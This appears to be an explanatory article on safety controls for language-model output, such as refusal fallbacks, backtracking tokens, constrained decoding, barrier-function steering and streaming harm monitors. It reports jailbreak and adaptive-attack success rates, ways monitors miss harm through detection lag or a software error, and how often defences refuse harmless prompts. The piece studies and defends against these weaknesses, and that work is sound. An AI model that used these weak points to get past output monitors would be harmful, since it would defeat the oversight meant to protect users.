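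This holds only if the software sends the whole refusal. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) describes a system that inserts only the opening words of a refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't", when it flags a prompt. The model writes the rest, and nothing prevents it from adding "but here is how". The paper's tests would probably have missed that, because they identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I can't", which the system had inserted.

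Templates can be far more useful. For example, a poisons centre could write a page on painkiller overdoses, and the service could send it whenever an answer on that subject triggers an alarm. A doctor can check the page by reading it, but somebody has to update the phone numbers, and the software has to pick the right page. The F-16's designers avoided that second problem by giving the fallback a single manoeuvre. A passage retrieved by a search is as trustworthy as a template only if people have reviewed the whole collection it comes from. On the open web, someone may have written the passage to mislead.

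A *grammar* is a set of rules that defines which strings are allowed. The software can enforce it by blocking tokens, as in the password example. This can guarantee that the output is a valid prescription form, but a field for a dose in milligrams will accept 5,000 as well as 500. A reviewer can read every output of a grammar that allows only twenty, so those outputs are templates. If the grammar includes a free-text field, the model can write anything there.

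### Deleting text and trying again

A service can delete tokens that it hasn't yet shown to anyone. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained language models to trigger this deletion themselves by producing a special reset token added to their vocabulary. The software then discards everything before the reset token and shows the user only what comes after.

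In the first stage of training, the researchers gave the model a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, and trained it to continue with the reset token and a safe answer. In the second stage, they trained it on pairs of answers to favour resetting after harmful text but not after harmless text. Most of the resetting came from the second stage. The larger model, Llama-3-8B, reset on 0.2% of the safety test prompts after the first stage and 49.9% after the second.

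On 1,033 harmful prompts, Llama with the reset token gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a similarly trained version without it. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. Deliberate attacks were harder to stop. When an attacker wrote the opening of Llama's answer, the success rate fell from 85% to 2.6%. But an attack that automatically rewrites known *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round safety training, still worked 37% of the time, down from 84%.

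In this design, one network is the primary controller, the monitor and the fallback, so a misleading prompt can disable all three. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention that the provider can separate out the fallback by discarding the model's new answer too when it resets, and sending a canned refusal instead.

Later work tried to delete less. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) pointed out that a full reset is wasteful when a model has written pages of good text and one toxic phrase, so its method goes back only as far as the fault. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) reduced the correction to a command to delete the last *x* tokens. They trained models on good answers with harmful passages inserted, so they knew exactly where each cut should fall. Reinforcement learning then rewarded safe answers and successful corrections, and penalised missed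 violations, failed corrections and needless deletions.

On a set of harmful queries, the share of harmful replies fell from 24–28% to 1–2% across five small models. When the researchers blocked the deletion command in one test, the share rose from 1% to 18%. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting harmful text rather than from not starting to write it.

Researchers have also adapted the idea to other kinds of model:

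- *SafeRI* (2026), for models that take images as well as text, cuts the answer just before the first clearly risky token and adds a bridging sentence such as "I should stop here" before a safe continuation.
- *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to recover from their own unsafe steps.
- *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) deals with models that fill in a block of text over many passes. These could in principle revise any word, but in successful attacks 80% of the risky tokens were still there 32 steps later. The method reopens those positions and generates them again.

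### Refusal and regeneration compared

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several fallbacks behind the same monitor, a small classifier that reads a large model's internal state after each segment of text. When the classifier detects danger, the full system deletes the segment and inserts a reminder to check for harm and refuse if necessary. It then samples 20 replacements and keeps the one the classifier rates safest. The table gives the range over two large models, with attack success averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak.

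| Response to an alarm | Attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51–65% | 1–5% |
| Fixed refusal | 1–2% | 64–73% |
| Delete, take the safest of 20 samples | 44–45% | 6–7% |
| Delete, add the reminder, take one sample | 16–27% | 8–11% |
| Delete, add the reminder, take the safest of 20 | 7% | 10–12% |

The harmless prompts were designed to resemble dangerous requests, as in "How do I whittle a knife?", so a fixed refusal would block a smaller share of ordinary questions. Even so, the comparison shows how much the consequences of a false alarm depend on the fallback. A refusal always leaves the harmless question unanswered, whereas regeneration gives the model another chance to answer it.

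Regeneration doesn't guarantee a safe result. If each sample is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 20 is safe is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 64% when *p* is 5% but only about 10% when *p* is 0.5%. The reminder helps because it raises *p*. If no sample passes the check, the system still uses the one with the highest score.

A service could instead send a fixed refusal at that point. Regeneration would then be another untrusted controller, meant to make answers more useful, and the guarantee would depend on the fallback refusal.

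### Taking over a bad prefix

A fallback model that takes over partway through an answer inherits the text it is supposed to repair, and that text influences what it writes next. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that models which refuse a harmful request at the outset tend to continue a harmful answer already under way. When the researchers interrupted the answer with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the same models often refused to continue.

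The way a service presents the old text may matter too. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight pieces of harmful advice, either as example answers to continue from or as documents to consult, and then asked questions on other subjects. A Gemini model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time with the documents, and 30 to 32 percentage points more often with the examples. Several other leading models showed no such difference.

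That experiment didn't involve a handover, but it suggests that a service should give the fallback model a partial answer as quoted material, not as the start of its own reply. Deleting the bad text from the model's input is safer still. The reset token and the delete command remove text only from what the user sees. Zhang, Chi and colleagues think this may help, because the model can use the harmful text to produce a safer answer. That is plausible for a model specially trained to recover, but a fallback model without that training is more likely to continue the harmful text.

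It isn't obvious how far back to cut. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports a test on failed solutions to competition maths problems. The researchers cut each solution at ten evenly spaced points and let the model continue 16 times from each. In the examples they show, the model often recovered from early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at some point and stayed low for later cuts. Harmful answers may behave differently, but the result suggests that deleting only the last sentence may not be enough.

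The service can also start again from the user's prompt. This removes the whole bad answer but keeps the prompt, which may have caused the problem.

### Why trust a smaller or older model?

Nobody can verify a language model the way they can verify bubble sort. Even a small model can have more than a billion numerical parameters, and reading them doesn't reveal what it will write. People trust a small model because it did well in tests or because it is too weak to do certain kinds of damage.

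Tests cover only a sample of prompts, and an attacker looks for others. An older model also has a record of use, but it is far shorter than that of the Boeing 747's control laws, which Sha trusted for what seems a similar reason. Airline pilots also weren't searching for inputs that would make those laws fail.

A model's weakness protects against some dangers, but not against ordinary harmful replies. A model that can't work out how to make a nerve agent can't explain it to anyone, and one that plans badly is unlikely to deceive people over a long period. But in tests by Sel and colleagues, before any training in backtracking, the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters gave harmful replies to 24% of the harmful queries, compared with 27% for the model with 8 billion.

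Falling back to a smaller model can greatly reduce the quality of answers. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a model with 1.7 billion parameters correctly answered 22% of a set of graduate-level science questions, while one with 32 billion correctly answered 58%. In medicine, a weak fallback may replace a harmful answer with a wrong one.

### Models that fail together

Ariane 501's backup failed because it ran the same software as the active unit. Two language models are rarely identical, but many have similar training data and methods, so they may fail on the same inputs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

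*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the main model and the fallback each fail on 10% of inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.26, both fail on about 3.3%. A service needs the fallback most when the main model has failed, and on those inputs the fallback would fail about a third of the time instead of a tenth.

The figure of 0.26 comes from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But pairs from different families accepted the same false claim almost as often as pairs from the same family (8.9% compared with 9.8%), and slightly more often when the verdicts were read another way. The models' individual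 error rates mattered more than their families, so a more accurate fallback may be a better choice than one from a different family.

Unfortunately, accurate models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

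Adding more models helps less than expected. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition maths and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. The finding rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that there are some inputs on which every available model fails. Choosing models that differ from each other helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by how poorly their replies compress together. Groups of five chosen to differ gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

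All of these experiments measured factual or mathematical errors, and harmful replies could be more or less correlated across models than these errors are. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that jailbreaks can transfer from one model to another, which is the case that matters most here. A jailbreak can't transfer to a fixed refusal because its words don't depend on the input.

### Is refusal a safe default?

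There are good reasons to keep a refusal as the last resort. For most requests, it leaves users where they were before they asked, apart from some lost time, and they can look elsewhere. A wrong dose or a working recipe for a poison, by contrast, can do permanent harm. A refusal is also quick and takes little compute, and an attacker's arguments can't change it.

How much harm refusals do depends on how often the monitor is wrong. Chiniya and colleagues report that an earlier defence refused 63% of the harmless prompts in one test set. Their own system refused 3% to 15% of harmless prompts, depending on the test, but the questions it blocked included how to have sex without getting pregnant and how to ask a roommate to move out. A service that repeatedly refuses such questions will drive people to one with weaker safeguards, much as pilots would have switched off an F-16 system that gave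 false alarms.

A refusal can be harmful when delay is dangerous, even if the user could look elsewhere. Someone who asks how many painkillers are fatal may be planning an overdose, or may be a parent whose child has just swallowed some. The monitor may receive the same words in both cases. Refusing to answer keeps the number from the first person but also leaves the parent without help during the minutes that matter. It may also discourage a person in crisis from asking anyone else. The situation can keep getting worse after the service refuses, as it can after a driverless car stops in a live lane.

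For medical and crisis topics, a better default is a reviewed text that declines to answer and tells the reader to call the local emergency number, contact a poisons centre or crisis line, and stay with the person at risk. A doctor can check every word in advance. The same text suits both people in the painkiller example, so the monitor doesn't need to distinguish between them. If the alarm is false, the reader doesn't get an answer and sees a phone number they don't need. The text still depends on working phone numbers for the right country and on someone answering the call.

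## From which partial texts can a safe ending still be reached?

Ending an answer early is enough to enforce a prefix-closed requirement, but not a requirement that the text end with something specific, such as the closing brackets of a data file or a warning after advice about medicines. In that case the fallback has to write the ending before it stops, so the monitor must switch while there is still room for that ending.

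### Room for a warning

Suppose a service allows at most 200 tokens per reply, and every reply must end with a fixed warning of 30 tokens. When the fallback takes over, it finishes the current sentence, which takes up to 12 tokens, and then adds the warning. It may need 42 tokens, so it has to take over after token 158, when 42 are left. If the model also writes token 159, the last token of the warning may be cut off.

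More generally, if the fallback needs *c* tokens to close the sentence and *r* tokens are left, it can finish exactly when

*c* + 30 ≤ *r*.

This inequality is the counterpart of *v*² ≤ 2*d* for the car. The tokens left correspond to the distance to the wall, and the tokens the fallback needs correspond to the braking distance. An unfinished sentence has an effect similar to the car's momentum, because the fallback needs tokens to end it.

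Switching after token 158 is right if the monitor can rely only on the limit of 12 tokens to close a sentence. A monitor that can compute *c* for the actual text can often wait longer. If the model finishes a sentence at token 165, 35 tokens are left and the warning needs only 30. The model may then start another sentence, provided the fallback could close it within four tokens after the first.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) gives the general rule. It defines the *need* of a partial text as the smallest number of further tokens that would make it valid. Before each step, the software blocks every token that would leave a need larger than the remaining token budget. If the need fits the budget at the start, every output is valid, whatever model or sampling method produces it. If it doesn't fit, the software can report that before the model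 writes anything. The rule also blocks as little as possible, since with any looser rule some model could produce an invalid output. On the data formats in the paper, it blocked nothing extra until the last 17 to 38 tokens.

### How a valid token leads to a dead end

The rule is a form of *constrained decoding*, in which software sets the probability of unacceptable tokens to zero before the model draws one. The simplest version, local masking, blocks only tokens that would immediately break a grammar. In JSON, a common data format, every opening bracket needs a closing one. A local mask blocks a closing bracket that matches nothing, but when three brackets are open and three tokens remain, it may still let the model open a fourth, which may leave too few tokens to close them all.

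A decoder that checks only the grammar of the text so far can reach a *dead end*, a partial text with no valid completion, or none short enough to fit. *ChopChop* (2025) calls a partial text *completable* if some continuation meets the requirement, and has the decoder produce only completable texts. To do that, the software must look ahead to a possible ending at every step.

Allowing longer outputs doesn't fix local masking. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens in JSON experiments hardly changed the share of outputs that matched the required format. The model could keep opening lists inside lists, which the grammar allowed, and nothing directed it towards an end. The paper's remedy is to track the distance to a valid ending.

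That distance is easy to compute for a simple grammar, but can be hard when validity depends on the whole text. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, works with a notation for the meaning of sentences in which an entry can point forward to a concept that the model has not written yet. An entry pointing two concepts ahead means the output can't end until the model has added at least two more. Zhang doesn't calculate the shortest ending. The software starts with one complete valid output that fits the limit, stores it, and then repeats these steps:

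1. Take the model's most likely next token and try to build a valid ending after it that fits the remaining budget.
2. If an exact check confirms the ending, write the token and store the new ending in place of the old one.
3. If not, try the model's next choice, and so on down to the token that comes next in the stored ending.
4. If none of the preferred tokens passes, write the next token of the stored ending.

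This applies Black-Box Simplex to text, and the same induction guarantees a valid output within the limit, even if the part that builds endings is unreliable.

Zhang tested the method on 1,132 sentences with a small Qwen model. The limit in the table is 68 tokens, which is long enough for about 90% of the reference answers. The score, out of 100, measures agreement with those answers.

| Method | Valid outputs | Score |
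|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 93.5% | 86.3 |
| Look for a new ending at every step, store none | 99.9% | 91.3 |
| Write freely under the mask, then delete back to a repairable point | 100% | 91.3 |
| Keep a stored ending | 100% | 91.3 |

The last three are almost equal in quality, but deletion removed up to 23 tokens from a single output, and a service can't delete tokens that a reader has already seen. When Zhang withheld three-quarters of the new endings, the method with a stored ending still completed all 1,132 outputs, while the method without one completed only 344. Zhang also tried reserving a fixed number of tokens, like the 42 in the warning example. The best fixed reserve, 16 tokens, scored about 1.5 points lower and filled gaps with placeholders in 162 outputs.

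Diffusion language models, which fill in a text out of order, can also reach a partial text that has no valid completion. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) accepts a token only after finding a text that proves the output can still be continued within the grammar. If the model keeps proposing tokens that fail this check, the software restores a stored text that passed and adds one token that the parser has identified as valid.

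All these guarantees cover only the form of the output. Every output in the last row of the table was valid, but the average score was 91, so some valid outputs had the wrong meaning.

### Checking a program before it is finished

A grammar can't show whether a program will crash. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) checks unfinished C programs for three faults: using a pointer that may lead nowhere, dividing by zero, and reading a variable before it has a value. Before accepting a token, the system uses a solver, a program that searches for logical proofs, to check whether any completion would avoid these faults.

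Suppose the model writes a line that divides 16 by a number the user supplies. If nothing earlier in the program rules out zero, no later line can repair the fault, and the system should block the token. If an earlier line returns when the number is zero, the same token is fine. In one of the paper's examples, the model had written a line that checked whether an array existed. When the researchers removed that line, the system rejected the bracket that would have read from the array.

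They ran the system with CodeLlama-13B, an older code-writing model, on 77 tasks at three levels of sampling randomness. The solver had five seconds for each check.

| Solver's answer | Share of checks | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| No safe completion exists | 39–46% | 0.001–0.002 seconds |
| A safe completion exists | 31–39% | 1.1–2.0 seconds |
| No answer in time | 22–25% | 5 seconds |

Rejecting a bad token is therefore faster than approving a good one. Including timeouts, each accepted token took about three seconds, so checking a function of 200 tokens would take around ten minutes. The time depended more on what the model was in the middle of writing than on the program's length. A half-written array index starting with "i" could become the variable i, a sum or a longer name, and the solver had to consider every possibility. The check was often quick once the statement was complete,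 so Maghera and colleagues suggest checking at the ends of statements.

Their computer-checked proof shows that the method blocks exactly the tokens with no safe completion, provided the solver always gives an answer. In the experiment, the solver gave no answer for about a quarter of the checks. The system accepted those tokens and relied on a later check of the whole text. When that check failed, the system could not go back, and any of the unchecked tokens might have been the cause. Rejecting the unchecked tokens would have kept the output safe but blocked some good code.

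Some of these programs reached dead ends. In C, an asterisk can mean "use what this pointer leads to", so after writing one the model needs a pointer that is safe to use, and often there wasn't one. Programs that had started to read an array were easier to rescue, because the model could leave out the bracket and test whether the array existed.

The evidence that the method makes programs safer consists of individual examples, with no count of how many finished programs were free of the three faults. The rules also omit most of how C handles memory, so a program that passes could still read past the end of an array.

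### Forecasting harm from inside the model

Researchers have trained networks to estimate how a partial text will end, because no solver can check whether every possible ending of a paragraph is harmless. The estimates are often based on the language model's *internal state*, the long list of numbers the model computes as it processes each token.

Karnik and Bansal, in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, borrow from reachability analysis, which works out the states from which a system will end up in failure. They give every partial text a score ℓ, which is 0.5 minus the probability, according to a classifier, that the text is offensive. A text counts as a failure when ℓ is zero or less. The *value* of an internal state *z* at step *t* is the lowest score the text will reach if the model carries on to the end:

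*V*(*z*ₜ) = min ℓ(*z*ₛ) over all steps *s* from *t* to the end.

If the scores will be 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the value is already −0.2 at the first token, so the monitor can raise the alarm while the text still looks harmless. A small network learns to estimate the value by working backwards from finished answers. At each step, its target is close to the lower of the current score and the value one token later.

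*V* predicts what the *primary controller* will do if nobody intervenes, whereas a recovery region depends on the *fallback*. Researchers therefore have to train a new *V* for each model. *V* also assumes that the model always picks its most likely token, but chat services usually sample at random. The paper defines another value that allows for interventions, but uses the simpler *V* for both the monitor and the steering.

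Karnik and Bansal trained the networks on answers to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 kinds of harm. They tested the networks on further BeaverTails prompts and on two other datasets, RealToxicity and UltraSafety, using five language models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. With Llama 2, the monitor caught 98% of the offensive completions and passed 75% of the inoffensive ones. For comparison, one earlier method flagged almost everything and another flagged almost nothing.

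Still, interrupting a quarter of the inoffensive completions is a lot of false alarms. About 14% of Llama 2's answers to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive. If the monitor performed equally well there, it would catch about 139 offensive answers in every 1,000 and interrupt about 215 inoffensive ones. A version trained only on how each answer ended let through 84% of the inoffensive completions, but it caught slightly fewer offensive ones and tended to raise the alarm later.

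When the estimated value is too low, the system can also steer the model. It tries random changes of limited size to the model's internal state and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. For prompts that had produced offensive answers, steering made 54% to 85% of the answers inoffensive, depending on the model. The answers also became less relevant to the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 generated a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm" instead of a violent passage. On Ministral-8B, the similarity between prompt and answer was 0.42, compared with about 0.55 for the two earlier methods.

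The classifier used here was trained on tweets to detect offensive language, so it might well rate a polite explanation of how to make a poison as safe. The same classifier graded the steered answers, so the results can't reveal harm that it misses.

Karnik and Bansal write that once the lowest future score is zero or less, a harmful completion is "guaranteed". This is true by definition for the exact value but not for the network's estimate, since the monitor wrongly flagged harm as inevitable in a quarter of the inoffensive completions.

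### Limiting how fast a score may fall

A filter can also keep a text safe without a forecast. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) tests its barrier filter on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using the classifier for cheerful text. The filter blocks any token that would lower the classifier's score below γ times its current value.

For a text with a score of 0.8, their strict setting (γ = 0.7) allows only tokens that keep the score at 0.56 or above. Their mild setting (γ = 0.2) allows a drop to 0.16, and a plain blacklist (γ = 0) allows a drop to zero. They report that the barrier filter achieved its goal with fewer interventions, perhaps because early corrections keep the text away from points where the filter would reject many tokens.

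The filter would block much ordinary writing because it treats neutral text as unsafe. For example, it would probably reject "The train leaves at nine." It is also slow, since the classifier has to reread the whole text for every candidate token. Checking only one token ahead can also reject text that merely looks bad at first, so Miyaoka and Inoue later proposed a version that checks several tokens ahead.

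They write that the inequality "guarantees" that the text stays in the safe set. This is nearly right as a statement about the classifier's score, and it applies to the actual text rather than a simplified model of it. If the score starts at zero or above and every added token passes, the score never becomes negative. But the guarantee also requires at least one token to pass at every step, and nothing in the method ensures this. The published algorithm goes down the list of tokens until it has found a set number that pass, and it has no instruction for when too few do. The filter can therefore reach a dead end, just as a local grammar mask can.

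### Steering the internal state with a barrier

Tran and colleagues apply the barrier to the internal state instead of the tokens, in a system called BarrierSteer. Their learned classifier gives each internal state a score *b*(*z*), which is positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the other. When a state falls on the wrong side, the system picks the smallest correction that satisfies

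∇*b*(*z*) · *u* ≥ −α*b*(*z*).

Here *u* is the change in the internal state from one token to the next, and the left-hand side is roughly how fast *u* changes the score *b*. The number α sets the strength of the correction. This is the inequality from the car's barrier filter with a learned score in place of 2*d* − *v*².

The training data came from nine kinds of jailbreak aimed at 320 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard set of tests. The table shows results for the same nine kinds of attack on 80 other requests, and for a tenth kind that adapts to the defence and was not used in training. All figures are percentages, given before and after adding BarrierSteer.

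| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge score | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
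| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

This is impressive against known attacks, and three of the four models lost little of their ability. The adaptive attack still succeeded against Gemma more than half the time, though results varied widely between training runs. Qwen's maths score fell by almost half, although Tran and colleagues describe the method as preserving utility. Reducing the steering to a tenth of its usual strength didn't restore the score, which was still 13.0. At 100 times the usual strength, the adaptive attack succeeded only 3% of the time, but Qwen refused 77% of the harmless prompts and its general knowledge score fell to 38%.

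A formula gives each correction directly, so it takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for the closest earlier method. A service can also train separate barriers for different kinds of harm and combine them into one score that never exceeds the lowest individual score. With barriers for 14 kinds of harm, the share of harmful answers from Qwen fell from 22.8% to 0.9%, compared with 4.7% on average with a single barrier.

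The paper's theorem guarantees that the correction keeps the internal state on the safe side if it is already there, and brings it back "exponentially" if it is not. The return can still be slow. At the strength used in the table, the theorem guarantees only that the distance to the boundary, as measured by the score, halves about every 69 tokens. Both guarantees assume that the correction changes the internal state in the simple way the equation describes, at least over a single step.

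Even with a perfect correction, the proof rules out harmful text only as far as the learned boundary is accurate. If the boundary classifies a guide to making a poison as safe, steering will not stop the model from writing it. Tran and colleagues state that they offer no strict worst-case guarantee for the generated text.

### Keeping a distance from the boundary

A barrier of this kind allows a state to sit at the very edge of the safe region, where a tiny error could push it out. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin. It builds on *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, which models a language model as a smooth process and proves that controlling only the first token can be enough to keep the output safe. Time in that process corresponds to depth in the network, as the tokens pass from one layer to the next.

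Their score *h* is a toxicity threshold minus a classifier's toxicity score for the last token, so the bare safety limit is *h* = 0. They want *h* to stay above a margin ε, and use the function

*V*(*h*) = log(*h*/(*h* − ε)).

This *V*, a *barrier Lyapunov function*, is a penalty rather than a forecast. It is small when *h* is large and grows without limit as *h* approaches ε. Whenever *h* is below a chosen comfortable level, the controller applies the smallest correction that shrinks the penalty. The theorem shows that *h* then never falls below the lower of its starting value and the comfortable level. The theorem requires a suitable starting state, a smooth classifier, unlimited corrections and a region in which changing the first token still affects the score.

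Singh and colleagues tested this on a toy model with two tokens, each a point on a circle. They set the margin at 0.1 and the comfortable level at 0.3, and ran 150 trials. With the earlier barrier, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.08. With the new one it was 0.34, but the average control effort rose more than 50-fold, from 0.43 to 24.2. The trials used no real text and didn't measure writing quality, so they don't show what corrections of that size would do to an answer.

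The new controller broke the margin that the theorem guarantees in two of the 150 trials (1.3%), but it never crossed the limit itself. The proof assumes that the controller acts continuously, while the simulation updated it in steps, which Singh and colleagues consider a plausible cause. The same gap would arise in real language models because they also have separate layers. When the researchers added a disturbance designed to do harm, the new controller broke its margin in 42% of trials and crossed the limit in 18%, compared with 55% for the earlier barrier.

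Singh and colleagues claim a guarantee only for their mathematical model and the classifier's score, not for deployed language models. Their margin can also allow for a known error in the score. For example, if the method needs a smooth copy of a classifier, and the copy's score is always within 0.05 of the original's, a margin of 0.1 on the copy leaves at least 0.05 on the original. They have no such bound on the difference between the classifier's score and real harm, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish one for every possible text.

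## Can a monitor recognise harmful text early enough to switch?

An answer that begins "To clear the drain, first mix" might go on to recommend baking soda and vinegar, or two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when combined. No monitor can distinguish the two answers after those six words, because they are still identical. This problem affects monitors that have to switch in time, but not classifiers that read finished answers.

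Classifiers trained on finished answers judge unfinished ones badly. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained one from the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5. It wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers when it read them whole and 37% when it judged them token by token. The classifier had not been trained on unfinished text, and checking after every token also gave it many more chances to make the few mistakes needed to stop an answer.

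### Labels for unfinished text

To train a monitor on the beginnings of answers, researchers have to decide which beginnings count as harmful. The simplest method, which BarrierSteer also uses, is to give every token the label of the finished answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, uses this method to train a monitor that estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful.

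With this method, the opening about the drain appears in the training data with both labels. If the two are equally common, training pushes the monitor towards estimating a 50% chance of harm for harmless words. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens where the monitor is most confident of harm. The monitor can then rate a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for a confident false alarm. They also averaged the monitor's score over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't stop an answer.

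Li and colleagues instead labelled single words in FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. A language model judged whether each sentence was harmful, and software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful. The researchers had first asked a strong model to pick out the harmful words, but its choices were not good enough. They acknowledge that their rule misses some nuances.

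Labelling whole sentences avoids having to decide whether a single word is harmful. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut answers off after different sentences and labelled each partial answer safe, uncertain or unsafe. Their dataset, StreamSafe, contains 62,000 complete and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the sentence where harm first appears.

A label can also forecast how harmful an unfinished text will become. In *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), four language models each wrote four continuations of every beginning. A safety classifier scored the 16 results from 0 to 1, and the average became the label. "To build a bomb, first you must" gives no instructions yet, but it gets a high label if most continuations give them. The monitor's performance depends on which models write the continuations. In one test, a monitor trained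 on continuations from a Llama model raised the alarm in time for 94% of harmful answers, compared with 86% for a monitor trained on continuations from a Qwen model.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor without labels for the beginnings of answers. It starts from a classifier trained on whole answers and uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. It selects the features, typically 32, that best distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. At each token, the monitor adds up the activity of these features, giving more weight to the most informative ones, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

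### Lag, buffer and delay

Unless it predicts the harm, a monitor has to see some harmful text before it can react. The *detection lag* is the number of tokens between the start of harmful content and the alarm. It has the same effect as the car's speed. A faster car needs more road to stop, and a monitor with a longer lag lets the model write more harmful text before the fallback acts. The buffer of held-back text corresponds to the distance to the wall. With a lag of *L* tokens and a buffer of *B*, the reader sees

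max(0, *L* − *B*)

harmful tokens. If the lag is 40 tokens and the buffer is 25, the reader sees 15.

A larger buffer would hide those 15 tokens, but every reader would wait longer for the first word. After that, the text would appear at its normal speed. The table assumes a model that writes 50 tokens a second.

| Buffer | Wait for the first word | Harmful tokens seen, lag of 10 | Lag of 40 | Lag of 150 |
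|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No extra wait | 10 | 40 | 150 |
| 25 tokens | 0.5 seconds | 0 | 15 | 125 |
| 40 tokens | 0.8 seconds | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| 150 tokens | 3 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 turns harmful, with a lag of 40 tokens. Increasing the buffer from 25 tokens to 40 then delays 10,000 readers by 0.3 seconds each, or 50 minutes in total, to hide 15 tokens from one person. The delay is worthwhile if those tokens contain the missing quantity in a recipe for a poison, but not if they are the end of an insult. A service could use a long buffer when the prompt concerns a dangerous subject and a short one otherwise.

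The average lag is a poor guide to buffer size, because readers see harmful text when the lag is unusually long. If the monitor misses the harm altogether, even holding back the whole answer doesn't help.

Measures against false alarms can delay detection. Suppose a monitor scores each harmless token −2 and each harmful one +2, and raises the alarm when the average over the last 16 tokens is above zero. The alarm then comes at the ninth harmful token. Computing time adds to the delay. If a check takes 36 milliseconds and the model writes 160 tokens a second, the model writes about six more tokens during the check.

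The service also has to stop the text once the monitor flags it. When Anthropic paid people to attack its first classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a way past them. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer, so a buffer of 25 tokens would have made little difference.

SentGuard, a system by Yu and colleagues, shows the reader each sentence only if it passes a monitor's check, which runs while the model writes the next sentence. They estimated the delay by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, with 36 milliseconds for each check. Pausing the model during every check would delay the end of the answer by 576 milliseconds. Checking while the model writes delays it by only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. The reader still has to wait for the first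 piece, which takes half a second to write at 20 tokens a second.

This buffer hides any sentence that the monitor recognises as harmful when checking it. If the monitor needs the next sentence to recognise the harm, the first sentence is already on the screen by then.

### When the alarms come

Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor stops an answer once it has counted *k* harmful tokens. Raising *k* increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a low *k* for a children's service and a higher one for customer support. With *k* set to whichever value from 1 to 10 worked best, their largest monitor caught 97% of the harmful answers in FineHarm's test set and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones.

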